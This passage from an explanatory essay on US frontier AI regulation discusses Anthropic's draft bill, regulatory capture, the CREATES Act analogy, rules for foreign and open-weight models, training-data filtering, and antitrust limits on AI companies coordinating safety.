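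Hashim considers Anthropic's draft bill better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's explanation that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some of the ideas on pacing were too new. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, since a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. In November, Amodei called for licensed testers and greater freedom for states, which answered two of the main criticisms, but only as principles.

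### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Large companies can use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic wanted to help set the pace of a race it was winning.

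Some drug makers have used safety restrictions on their products as a reason to refuse to sell samples to generic makers, which needed the samples to show that their copies were equivalent. In 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets generic makers sue for access. An AI law that relied on shared tests would need to give later developers a similar right and provide an arbitrator to stop the first developer from overcharging for the tests.

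Amodei's principles are open to a different objection. A law that covers only companies near the frontier is hard to call a barrier to small entrants, since it exempts them, but the exemption also lets later developers build dangerous models under lighter rules. Congress can't fully protect small companies from the cost of safety and also make every dangerous model equally safe. It could reduce this conflict by basing safety duties on a model's capability and payments on a company's revenue. A start-up with a dangerous model would then need the same safeguards as Anthropic but pay a smaller share of the testing costs.

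### Foreign developers and open-weight models

A national law can set conditions for selling a foreign company's model, even though it can't stop the company from training one. REACH does this for chemicals by requiring importers to register. This approach would work reasonably well for a closed model sold to businesses, but poorly for weights that anyone can download from a server abroad. In that case, American developers would pay for safeguards while some foreign rivals didn't.

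Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This argument applies to rules that slow capabilities, but not to rules that only require safeguards, because a distilled model doesn't inherit the original model's filters. Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter export controls and coordination with China on safety. Some cooperation may be possible, since the Chinese company Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues.

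For open-weight models, the duties have to apply before release. Tse and colleagues would also set lower danger thresholds for these models than for closed ones, and they consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences. Models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining much better than models whose developers add protections later, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information while using the model.

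A closed developer's output filters are of little use to an open-weight developer, because anyone running the model can leave them out. Under the REACH principle that companies pay only for what they need, the open-weight developer would not have to pay for those filters, but it would still have to pay for test questions and trials.

### When may rivals cooperate?

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, even for a good cause. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court didn't accept public safety as a justification for restricting competition. An agreement among AI companies to delay their models could face the same objection.

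Courts have reason to be wary, because rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. In the two-developer example, each company would earn 8 if they agreed to share the cost of designing safeguards, but 10 if they agreed to drop them.

Kaplan says companies could adopt Pachocki's proposal individually. Doing so is legally safer than making a joint agreement, although a court could still infer an agreement from private discussions followed by identical behaviour. Sharing test methods and reports of dangerous incidents is also less risky than agreeing on release dates, as long as the companies don't exchange prices or product plans.

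Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by requiring the limits itself. The Defense Production Act also already gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A similar agreement for AI could let companies share costs and pace their work under official supervision, but a later developer could still refuse to join.
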